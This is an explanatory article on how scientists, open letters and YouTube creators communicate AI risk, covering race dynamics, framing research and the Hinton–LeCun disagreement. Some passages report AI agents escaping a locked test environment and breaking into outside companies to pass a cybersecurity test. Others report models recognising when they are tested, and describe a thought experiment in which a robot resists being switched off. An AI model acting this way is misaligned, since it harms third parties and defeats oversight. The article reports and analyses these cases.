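# Public communication of AI risk by scientists and science communicators, and its effect on policy debate

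## What do "AI risk" and "framing" mean in this debate?

Public communication of AI risk means telling people outside the field that artificial intelligence may do serious harm, usually in the hope that they will support rules for the companies that build it. For years researchers did this mainly in papers and open letters. Since 2023 the warnings have spread to YouTube channels, podcasts and documentaries, and some popular science presenters now make them for pay. A science communicator explains science to the public, for a living or by habit, usually without being a specialist in the subject. Many science communicators are also creators, meaning that they make videos, podcasts or posts for an online audience of their own.

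### Three claims under one name

Some warnings concern present harms, meaning damage that AI is already doing or will soon do, such as biased decisions, lost jobs, misinformation and harm to children. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) already listed biased data distorting credit and criminal-justice decisions, facial recognition eroding privacy, and car autopilots creating new kinds of driving risk.

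Other warnings concern existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. People who issue them are usually thinking of superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built such a system, so the case for worry rests on argument and on the behaviour of weaker systems.

Many harms fall between the two. For example, an engineered pathogen made with an AI system's help could kill millions without ending humanity. Companies often call such harms "catastrophic risks", but the term can also include extinction. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary safety framework from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applies it to both existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. Survey questions about "catastrophe" and "extinction" therefore measure different things.

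The AI race is the competition between companies or countries to build more powerful AI first. People who cite it as a risk argue that it weakens safety precautions and so makes every other harm more likely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), lists loss of control, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption, and says a commercial race to the bottom can make them more acute. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, rejects the idea that Amodei should set the industry's pace, but answers this claim with "Yes, absolutely." Someone can accept the claim and still think extinction far-fetched, because a company that cuts testing short may release a biased hiring tool as easily as a system it cannot control.

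People who work on AI's present harms sometimes object that talk of existential risk draws concern away from those harms. This claim is called the distraction hypothesis. It assumes that the total amount of concern is fixed, which may be wrong, since a person can start to worry about both at once.

### The logic of the race

Take two companies, A and B, that are building the same kind of system. Each can be careful, which costs months of extra testing, or it can hurry. Coming first is worth 100 and coming second is worth nothing. If both go at the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. Each company that hurries also adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that wipes out the gains of both. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. On average the companies can expect:

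| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A 50, B 50 | A 0, B 80 |
| A hurries | A 80, B 0 | A 30, B 30 |

If B is careful, A expects 50 from being careful and 80 from hurrying (a certain win, less a one-in-five chance of losing everything). If B hurries, A expects nothing from being careful and 30 from hurrying (half of 100, times a 60% chance of no disaster). A therefore gains 30 by hurrying whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both hurry and end up with 30 each when they could have had 50. Askell and colleagues point out that companies that all cut back on safety hold much the same positions as if all had cooperated, but with riskier systems.

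Game theorists call this table a prisoner's dilemma. It is a type of collective action problem, in which everyone would do better if all cooperated but each expects to do better by defecting. Neither company has to be reckless for this to happen. Both would prefer the outcome in the top left-hand corner, but fear of a less careful rival is enough to make them abandon it. The figures also cover only the companies' own gains. When both hurry, there is a 40% chance of disaster, and much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product or owned a share.

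The argument depends on how much coming first is worth. If first place is worth 60 and second place 40, with everything else unchanged, the incentive to race disappears. A developer facing a careful rival gets 50 by being careful and 48 by hurrying, and one facing a hurrying rival gets 32 by being careful and 30 by hurrying. Askell and colleagues concede that the advantage of being first may be weak in AI, because latecomers can use the leader's research and wait to see what customers and regulators want. They present their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios, not as a prediction.

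A penalty can also remove the incentive to hurry. If any company in the original table is fined 40 for hurrying, then hurrying brings 40 against a careful rival, where care brings 50, and a loss of 10 against a hurrying rival, where care brings zero. This is why people who make the race argument so often end by asking for a law. Drug companies also want to reach the market quickly. Askell and colleagues think that, similarly, these companies do not race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and market pressure have made unsafe products expensive for the firms that sell them.

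When the players are countries, there is no government above them to collect the fine. Some people conclude from the same table that countries need a treaty, while others conclude that a country should race faster, since hurrying is the better reply to anything the rival does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the second view as a prisoner's dilemma and then argues against it. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across most tasks.) The paper's main objections are that racing sacrifices safety, that the prize may be smaller than racers suppose, and that one side's racing makes the other side more likely to race. If the last objection is right, A cannot treat B's choice as fixed while making its own, and the table does not describe the situation correctly.

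Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested whether people behave this way in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, in which 338 participants played a race in pairs. A Safe choice moved a player one step. An Unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and earned more immediately, but it raised that player's own chance of a setback, up to a ceiling of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that a higher ceiling would make people more careful and that players' appetite for risk would matter. Neither prediction held, and Unsafe play was as common at 60% as at 90%. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe when their opponent had just done so. Falling behind also seemed to matter, but that result was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. These patterns fit the idea that fear of a rival drives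 unsafe choices, but the researchers looked for them only after their own hypotheses had failed, and a setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

Anthropic is a real example. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI policy research centre GovAI, recounts that the first version of the company's policy, from 2023, committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported one executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense with competitors "blazing ahead". The reason given in the new policy is very close to the table: if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Seven months later, The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace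 AI development* reported that Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down and that Sam Altman, who runs its rival OpenAI, agreed with him. If the argument is right, we would expect rivals to both say they would like more care. But both companies also have an interest in being told that they cannot stop alone, and Karpf notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote.

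### Why telling people the facts may not be enough

Researchers in science communication use the term "deficit model", or "deficit view", for the assumption that people oppose experts because they lack information, so supplying the information will change their minds. Under this assumption, the obvious response to a real danger is to explain it. In *The lure of rationality*, Simis, Madden and colleagues (2016) asked why the view persists when research shows that communication is more complicated. Part of their answer is that scientists' training leads them to believe that the public processes information rationally.

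Researchers moved away from the deficit view partly because they found that knowledge of science is a poor predictor of attitudes towards it. People who do well on textbook science questions are only slightly more favourable to science than people who do badly. *Insanity is doing the same thing over and over again*, an essay in the *Journal of Science Communication*, cites evidence that scepticism towards science often comes from the values and worldviews that people connect with a topic. More evidence about the science does not address that kind of scepticism. For example, a voter who distrusts government could accept every technical claim about superintelligence and still oppose a licensing agency.

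The reaction against the deficit model may have gone too far. In *The Evidence Against the Deficit Model May Not Be What You Think*, Besley and Yeo point out that the weak relationship holds for textbook knowledge, which is only one kind. They see substantial evidence that well-designed messages, including one-way messages, can change beliefs and feelings when they address risks and benefits, what other people do and approve of, what the listener can do, or why the speaker deserves trust. If so, a video about how a neural network learns would probably do little to build support for regulation, while a video about what could go wrong and who could prevent it might do more. The deficit model also fits AI poorly because experts disagree about the size of the danger, so there is no settled answer for the public to learn.

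### Framing

A frame is the aspect of an issue that a message emphasizes, such as jobs, extinction or national rivalry. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) uses the political scientist Robert Entman's definition, in which to frame is to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them prominent, so as to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, who is in the wrong or what to do about it. Druckman (2001) complains that the word typically lacks a consistent meaning because so many fields use it.

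For reading experiments, one distinction matters most. Emphasis framing stresses one consideration over others:

- "A law on AI testing would protect children from harmful chatbots."
- "A law on AI testing would help humans keep control of AI."

Both sentences are about the same law, and they give different reasons for it. Equivalence framing words the same fact differently:

- "There is a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe."
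- "There is a 90% chance that AI will not cause a catastrophe."

Changing the units is also a form of framing, according to *Equivalence and emphasis frames*. A constant risk of 1% a year is a risk of nearly 10% over a decade, and the second figure may sound much worse.

When two groups get the same information in equivalent wordings and answer differently, the wording caused the difference. Experiments on AI messages mostly compare emphasis frames, where one group may answer differently because it heard a better argument, or one that was new to it. A "framing effect" in these experiments is therefore often ordinary persuasion and doesn't imply that anyone was tricked.

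A frame is also different from a position. Brewer and colleagues describe two frames that recur in news about technology: "social progress", in which the technology solves problems, and "Pandora's box", in which it runs out of control. In the coverage they examined, from March to October 2020, the progress frame appeared in 55% of items and Pandora's box in 33%. The first leans in favor of AI and the second against it. A public accountability frame leans neither way, and journalists have used it to support both funding AI research in the name of national security and banning government facial recognition. A national rivalry frame can likewise support a call for a treaty or for faster development.

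### Four outcomes, and three ways to measure them

A message about AI risk can change people's concern, their support for a policy, the issue's salience (how important they think it is compared with other issues) or their political action, and it can change one of these without changing the others. Suppose a woman watches an hour-long video about superintelligence and becomes more worried. She favours a law that requires safety tests before release, but she would have favoured it last week too, so her support for the policy has not changed. She still names prices as the country's most important problem, so the salience of AI risk has not risen enough to change her answer. She also takes no political action, such as writing to her representative, joining a group or changing her vote.

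Concern about AI may not lead someone to support a policy, because they also have to believe that the policy would reduce the danger and that the people running it are competent. Support can also be so high already that it has little room to grow. Salience is harder to shift because issues compete. Anyone can favour a hundred policies at once, but AI can only move up a list of priorities if something else moves down. Researchers call the media's power over that list agenda-setting. *Notes on frames and framing effects* (2021), a glossary on a personal blog, distinguishes agenda-setting, which varies how much emphasis an issue gets, from framing, which varies how a message describes it. A lawmaker who sees strong support and low salience may conclude that few people will base their vote on the issue, and leave it alone.

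Acting on a danger takes time, effort and efficacy, the belief that the danger can be reduced and that one's own action would help. A warning that makes disaster sound inevitable could raise a viewer's concern while lowering their efficacy. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues against talking about AI as a roll of the dice with fixed odds, and says the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. Whether or not this describes AI accurately, it gives listeners a reason to think that action could help.

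Most of the evidence on these outcomes comes from three kinds of study. An opinion poll records what share of people hold a view at one moment. Repeating it with the same wording can show a change, but not whether a documentary or a round of layoffs caused it. A survey experiment shows randomly chosen groups different messages and compares their answers. If 60% of those who read a warning favour a law, against 54% of those who read nothing, the estimated effect of the warning is six percentage points. Such estimates usually measure the effect a few minutes after reading, on people who agreed to read the message and heard no opposing argument. A message test asks people which messages they find most convincing, often without a comparison group that sees none. It can rank messages by appeal, but if 70% call a message convincing, they may be the same 70% who already agreed with it. All three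 kinds of study normally record what people say, so a respondent who promises to call a senator counts the same whether or not she calls.

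## Which scientists have warned the public, and what did they ask for?

On 30 October 1983 Carl Sagan, the astronomer who had presented the television series *Cosmos*, warned in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers across the United States, that a nuclear war could bring months of cold and darkness. The next day he and other scientists opened a conference on the subject in Washington. The paper behind the warning, *Nuclear Winter: Global Consequences of Multiple Nuclear Explosions*, by Richard Turco, Sagan and three colleagues, did not appear in *Science* until 23 December.

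Turco and colleagues had estimated how much smoke burning cities would send into the atmosphere and how much sunlight it would block. In many of their simulated nuclear wars, temperatures over land fell to between −15 and −25°C. Other scientists reviewed the results at a closed meeting in April, before Sagan presented them to the public, but the paper had not yet been published. He then argued in *Foreign Affairs* that governments should cut their arsenals until no war could cause such cooling. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a more detailed climate model and reported much milder cooling in the same journal. Critics said Sagan had oversold an early result.

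Scientists who warn about AI have worked much as Carl Sagan's group did when it warned about nuclear winter, writing technical papers for colleagues and short, alarming statements for everyone else. But Sagan's group had a model built on known physics, and within three years other researchers had redone the calculation and corrected it. Nobody can check the warnings about superintelligence this way because it does not exist yet, so the public has had to judge the AI warnings largely by who gives them.

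### From research to a pause

On 1 May 2014, *The Independent* published a warning by the cosmologist Stephen Hawking, the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. They argued that no law of physics stops machines from outthinking people, and that such machines might then improve their own design. They wrote that the effects of AI would depend in the short run on who controlled it, and in the long run on whether anyone could. They complained that hardly anybody outside a few small institutes was studying the problem, and asked for more research.

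This request required nothing of the AI companies. Tegmark had just helped found the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. In January 2015, the institute followed up with an open letter on research priorities. Many leading AI researchers signed it, and Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for grants.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree to one. Companies and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety rules. The signatories also asked for new regulators, liability for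 harm and tracking of large computing clusters. They warned of an "out-of-control race" to build digital minds that even their makers could not reliably control, but also of propaganda and lost jobs, so the letter covered present harms as well as existential risk.

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, and by 5 May there were 27,565. They included Russell, Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who had won the Turing Award, his field's top prize. The physicist John Hopfield and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who both won Nobel prizes the following year, also signed, as did Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the 2019 analysis of the race by Askell and colleagues. In its answers to common questions, the Future of Life Institute (2023) acknowledged that not all signatories agreed with the whole letter, and that pranksters had added false names before the official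 release. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who signed, argued at the time that the problem was unreliable systems in wide use, whether or not anyone was close to superintelligence.

No major company paused. Musk, the letter's most prominent signatory, was quietly founding his own AI company at the time, according to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*.

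Geoffrey Hinton had not signed the letter. He had shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI. On 1 May 2023 he told the *New York Times* that he had left his job at Google. He had not wanted to criticise Google or its rivals while he worked there, and Fourlis (2026), in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, likewise reports that he left to speak freely about a technology he had helped to create. Hinton said that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or more, as he once had. He wanted companies to stop scaling up their systems until they knew whether they could control them, which was close to what the letter had asked for.

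The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May. Its single sentence ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war among the dangers that the world should treat as a priority. The organisers said that people found it hard to voice their worries about the most severe risks, and that they hoped a short text would make it easier. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu, Bill Gates and the climate writer Bill McKibben. The climate scientist Alan Robock of Rutgers University, who has spent much of his career modelling nuclear winter, also signed.

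The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed this statement, which named no policy. None of them had signed the pause letter, which would have required them to stop training their next models. Their signatures on the statement are good evidence that the risk of extinction had become respectable to discuss, but little evidence of what the three men would accept to reduce it.

### Prohibition

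The Future of Life Institute launched the next major statement on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and under control, and the public strongly supports it. The pause proposed in 2023 was to last at least six months, but this prohibition would end only when its conditions were met, which might never happen. The signatories did not say who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus.

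Russell, who signed, described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". In his view, it simply required adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think might cause human extinction. Bengio emphasized research, saying scientists must first work out how to design systems that cannot harm people. Both descriptions fit the proposal's safety condition better than the word "prohibition", and someone could sign with either in mind.

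Hardin (2026) lists the first signatories for the institute in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Besides Hinton, Bengio and Russell, they included Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump; and Paolo Benanti, a papal adviser on AI. Evangelical leaders, actors and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex also signed. In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety and put their total number at more than 50,000.

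"In the past, it's mostly been the nerds versus the nerds," Tegmark told reporters. That fairly describes how the range of signatories had widened since 2023, although the 2014 article already came partly from outside AI research, since three of its four authors were physicists. The 2023 signatories included the people who had invented the technology and the people selling it, and soldiers, clergy and politicians joined in 2025. Of the four who wrote the 2014 article, Hawking had died in 2018, and the other three backed the new statement, Russell and Wilczek as signatories and Tegmark as president of the institute behind it.

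Tegmark had also written to the heads of all the major American AI developers, without expecting them to sign. He said he sympathised with them because each felt an irresistible pressure not to fall behind. He wanted to stigmatise the race until the US government stepped in. In The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*, he cites human cloning as a precedent, since it could have been very profitable, but scientists and the public came to find it repellent and governments eventually banned it. The comparison helps him argue against the claim that any profitable technology is inevitable, but it is weaker on enforcement, because human cloning has never offered a country a military advantage over its rivals.

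### Pacing

Public statements came much faster in 2026. On 13 July, more than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates urged governments to prepare immediately for economic change that could be larger and far faster than the Industrial Revolution (CMS, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). Eight days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents had been trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

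On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately slow progress. An early copy had 1,171 signatures, and a day after publication Nolan (2026) reported a higher total in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

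The signatories did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Mowshowitz, a blogger who supports the letter, argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this is why so many people signed, since they could support building a way to slow down while doubting that anyone should use it. The organisers had also chosen the new word "pacing" over "pause" and "slowdown", and had not spelled out the danger of extinction. Signatories' comments on the website support his explanation. *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, in The Decoder, highlights Danny Sawyer of Google, who thinks that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he would rather have a plan than panic. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" and said that survival required coordination to slow it.

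OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying companies "may have to pace the rate of AI development". Company leaders had now backed the extinction statement and the idea of pacing, neither of which would have stopped their work immediately, but not the pause letter or the prohibition. Their motive may be self-interest or a sincere belief that a company that stops alone achieves nothing.

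Some people reject pacing because they fear extinction. Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. His September reply, *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, argues that slowing down on the way to superintelligence does nothing about the danger of reaching it. If nobody will ever be able to control such a system, he is right that more time only delays the disaster. Pacing makes sense if people might use the extra time to find a way to control it.

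Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he said a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities might be necessary. The post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

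Coxon's evidence was mostly what colleagues had told him. He said executives used milder language with the press than in private, and he pointed out that he had left before any of his shares vested to show that he was not promoting anyone's product. But he had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors, though he feared it would have to as the pressure grew. He also told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction. A senior colleague supported his account of what people in the company believe. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% and admitting that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence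 (making it reliably do what people intend). His estimate is a personal judgement, not the output of a model that others could check.

Eight days after Coxon resigned, Hinton briefed members of Congress privately at the US Capitol. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, reported beforehand that Senator Bernie Sanders had called the meeting and had also invited Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face breach. Asked how long lawmakers had to act, Hinton said "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." He told reporters afterwards that AI was now designing better AI, and said "We need to slow down." He also called the breach a "little Chernobyl", according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*. Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu*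 reports that Lieu, who had signed the extinction statement three years earlier, responded that people should control AI, not the other way round.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, posted a warning on 22 November. An Anthropic mathematician had just claimed to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, with help from the company's model Claude. Wang reasoned that if AI could do this, it was already intelligent enough to surpass people in every field and lacked only specialist know-how and practical experience. He also found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a system that improved itself without constraint. But Raj (2026) noted in *Superintelligence is arriving* that mathematicians were still checking the proof, so Wang had based much of his case on a result that might not hold.

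Wang asked the industry to take "meaningfully different actions" and to stop treating superintelligence as inevitable. In a later post, quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he cited Meta's delay of its Muse model and said that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wanted all companies to put most of their computing power into serving customers rather than into self-improving AI. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with the main point of the warning but objected that Wang had not offered to slow Meta down or asked the government to step in. In a Common Dreams article, Fithian proposed immediately stopping the training of new frontier models and negotiating a deal with China. The day before Wang posted, protesters in London had held a March Against AI Extinction.

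### The scientists who disagree

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks they are wrong about the danger. He expects machines to become smarter than people one day, and he left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, at the end of 2025 to try to build such machines himself. He objects that large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, will not become smarter than people. They learn mainly from text, so in his view they lack the understanding of the physical world that lets a cat plan a jump. In October 2023 he told the *Financial Times* that debating existential risk was premature until someone had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat.

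LeCun has also argued mathematically that language models should almost always fail at long pieces of reasoning. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and that nothing brings it back. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens is still correct is then (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 1%, that chance is about 37% after 100 tokens and 0.004% after 1,000.

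The arithmetic is right, but the assumption that errors are permanent is doubtful, because a system that can run a program and see that it failed can try again. In July OpenAI's agents found an unknown flaw in a piece of software, gained the privileges they needed to reach the internet, and worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. The attack took many steps, and an early mistake could have ended it. It took place entirely inside computers, so it does not refute LeCun's claim about the physical world, but it suggests that a system can do serious damage without understanding the world as a cat does.

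LeCun's other main argument is that a machine would not want to dominate unless somebody built that drive into it. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that humans have this drive because they evolved as social animals that competed for status, and that intelligence alone does not produce it.

Russell answered LeCun in a public Facebook exchange the same year by describing a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. If a person might switch it off and the robot can stop that person, doing so is part of the best plan for fetching the coffee, even if the robot has no wish to survive or dominate. LeCun replied that only an incompetent designer would give a powerful machine such an open-ended goal with no safeguards and no means of adding more when it misbehaved. He thus accepted that a badly specified goal could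 be dangerous, but disagreed with Russell about whether engineers can specify goals and safeguards well enough.

The July breach partly supports both LeCun and Russell. By OpenAI's account, the agents pursued no goal beyond solving the test, which fits LeCun's view that machines do not spontaneously want power. But they broke into other companies to solve it, which is roughly what Russell's coffee robot would do. For the test, OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse harmful requests, so the incident is poor evidence of how well safeguards work when developers leave them on.

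The same disagreement appeared in the magazine Persuasion in 2026. In his essay *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti argued that developers do not understand how their own systems work and that there is no technical way in sight to control much smarter ones. He thought governments could enforce a treaty because almost all the most advanced chips come from one manufacturer in Taiwan, which depends on machines from a single Dutch firm, and because data centres are visible in satellite images. He added that more efficient chips and algorithms could make this monitoring impossible within a few years.

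Persuasion then published a reply by a writer with decades of experience in computing, who disputed three assumptions behind Miotti's case. The first is that intelligence can be measured on one scale for people and machines. The writer considers it a subjective judgement, like beauty. This is a fair objection to phrases like "1,000 times smarter", but it weakens the warnings themselves less, because the danger comes from what a system can do, such as hacking better than any human defender, and depends little on whether anyone can assign it an IQ.

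The writer's objection to runaway self-improvement is stronger. Programs that write programs are nothing new, since computers have translated one programming language into another for decades, and real processes almost always level off. People who expect an intelligence explosion do need to explain why each improvement should make the next one easier. But self-improvement could level off far above human ability, which would be enough for Hinton's argument.

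The third assumption, which the writer calls preposterous, is that machines will develop their own goals and even decide to exterminate humanity. The writer also says AI has become easier to inspect because users can now read a chatbot's reasoning as it works. Coxon disagrees. He says more capable models are becoming harder to monitor, and that researchers now routinely see models recognise when someone is testing them. If he is right, the reasoning a user reads may be a poor guide to what a model would do outside a test.

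The writer still wants independent experts to monitor, test and approve the more powerful systems, which is close to what the 2023 pause letter asked for. It would therefore be a mistake to think that everyone who rejects the extinction warnings opposes regulation. Some of them think the warnings point at the wrong danger. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, responding to Wang, denied that superintelligence was coming at all and said the threat was the people in control of the technology. (Whether talk of extinction distracts from such threats is a separate question, which experiments can help to answer.)

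Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object on different grounds. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the danger from AI depends on how much power people give it, which grows slowly because hospitals, banks and factories take years to adopt new tools. They say this leaves time to find faults and strengthen defences. They oppose policies that concentrate control of AI, because a single failure could then do more damage. LeCun makes a similar argument from the history of jet engines, which engineers made safe through decades of testing and repair. He thinks nobody in 1925 could have written useful rules for jet airliners.

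The disagreement that matters most for policy is whether developers will be able to fix serious failures after they happen. Engineers can investigate a crash and learn from it, but Hinton, Bengio and Russell fear that the first serious failure of a superintelligence might leave nobody able to correct it, so they think the safety work has to come before the system exists. LeCun doesn't expect a sudden jump to superintelligence. He thinks developers will build slightly more capable machines each year and fix what goes wrong, and that rules written today would be for machines whose design nobody yet knows.

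## Which science communicators took up the subject, and who pays for it?

Most people who hear about the argument between Hinton and LeCun will hear about it from a professional video maker. Rob Miles, a British YouTuber, has explained AI safety for about ten years and was probably the first to do so on YouTube. In 2025 Austin Chen of Manifund, a platform that funds charitable projects, and Marcus Abramovitch, who awards grants through it, estimated what such videos achieve for their cost (Abramovitch and Chen 2025, *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*). While working on the estimate, Abramovitch asked about 50 people to name AI safety creators, and all of them named Miles first.

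Several other channels now cover little besides AI risk. Rational Animations makes animated explainers. Drew Spartz's Species began with news about the AI companies and has moved towards stories about how a superhuman system might take over. AI in Context, presented by Aric Floyd, belongs to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. For a film about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Floyd interviewed Soares for five hours and also spoke to the congressman Bill Foster and to Dean Ball, a former adviser to Donald Trump on AI. The channel's team said it did not agree with everything in the book.

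General science channels bring AI to people who subscribed for other topics, such as black holes. Hank Green's SciShow covers every branch of science, and Veritasium became known for physics. Kurzgesagt, a Munich animation studio with more than 20 million subscribers, released a film in 2024 about whether AI would be humanity's final invention.

Interview podcasts let scientists present their warnings directly to listeners. Steven Bartlett, the entrepreneur who hosts *The Diary of a CEO*, has interviewed both Hinton and Russell at length. *The AI Doc*, a documentary on the subject by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, premiered at the Sundance film festival in January 2026.

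Most of the figures below come from The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, and those for AI in Context come from 80,000 Hours.

| Channel or film | Main subject | Audience | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in Context | AI risk | over 10 million and 3 million views for its first two films | early 2026 |
| Species | AI risk | over 300,000 subscribers | spring 2026 |
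| SciShow | all science | 1.8 million views for one sponsored episode on AI | spring 2026 |
| Veritasium | all science | over 20 million subscribers | spring 2026 |
| *The AI Doc* | AI risk | 5.8 million views of the trailer | spring 2026 |

These figures aren't directly comparable, because a Veritasium subscriber may never have watched anything about AI, and someone who saw a trailer may not have seen the film. But one of the first two films on AI in Context, a new channel, passed ten million views, so a specialist channel can reach a large audience.

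Some creators with smaller followings reach people whom none of these channels reach. Janet Oganah, who posts on TikTok as JatGPT, was born in Kenya and has lived most of her adult life in London. About 70% of her audience are women, and many of her viewers belong to the African diaspora. She talks about AI mainly in relation to work.

### Why campaign groups hire creators

For about a decade, rich donors who feared extinction from AI spent hundreds of millions of dollars on nonprofits and grants, mostly to persuade elite institutions to take the danger seriously. Jeffrey Ladish followed that route when he left Anthropic in 2022 and founded Palisade Research, which studies how AI systems can evade human control. A couple of years later, he decided that the field had plenty of research and needed people who could explain it.

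ControlAI, Andrea Miotti's campaign for a ban on superintelligence, gets far more views by sponsoring creators than from its own YouTube channel. All the videos on that channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. One paid collaboration with a creator in 2025 drew 1.6 million, about 200 times as many, and the SciShow episode in the table, which ControlAI sponsored, drew slightly more. Miotti, who also lobbies legislators, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that there was a "massive awareness gap" and that people now get much of their information from creators. The ratio of 200 somewhat exaggerates the advantage of sponsorship, because a group that can hire other people's channels has little reason to build up its own. Even so, ControlAI would have needed years to build an audience as large as the one it could reach through SciShow.

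A creator also brings an audience that already trusts them, and a campaign group that sponsors a science channel hopes to benefit from that trust. Joe Hanson, who hosts *Be Smart* on PBS, said of this trust, "It is our currency," in Scientific American's *Science YouTuber Hank Green used AI to research his videos*.

### Where the money comes from

Sponsors can get a mention at the start of a video, and they can also help write it. Arthur Frost, a writer at Rational Animations, co-wrote one script with Miotti, adapting the online document *The Compendium*, and ControlAI commented on successive drafts. Rational Animations disclosed all of this in *RA x ControlAI video* when it released the film.

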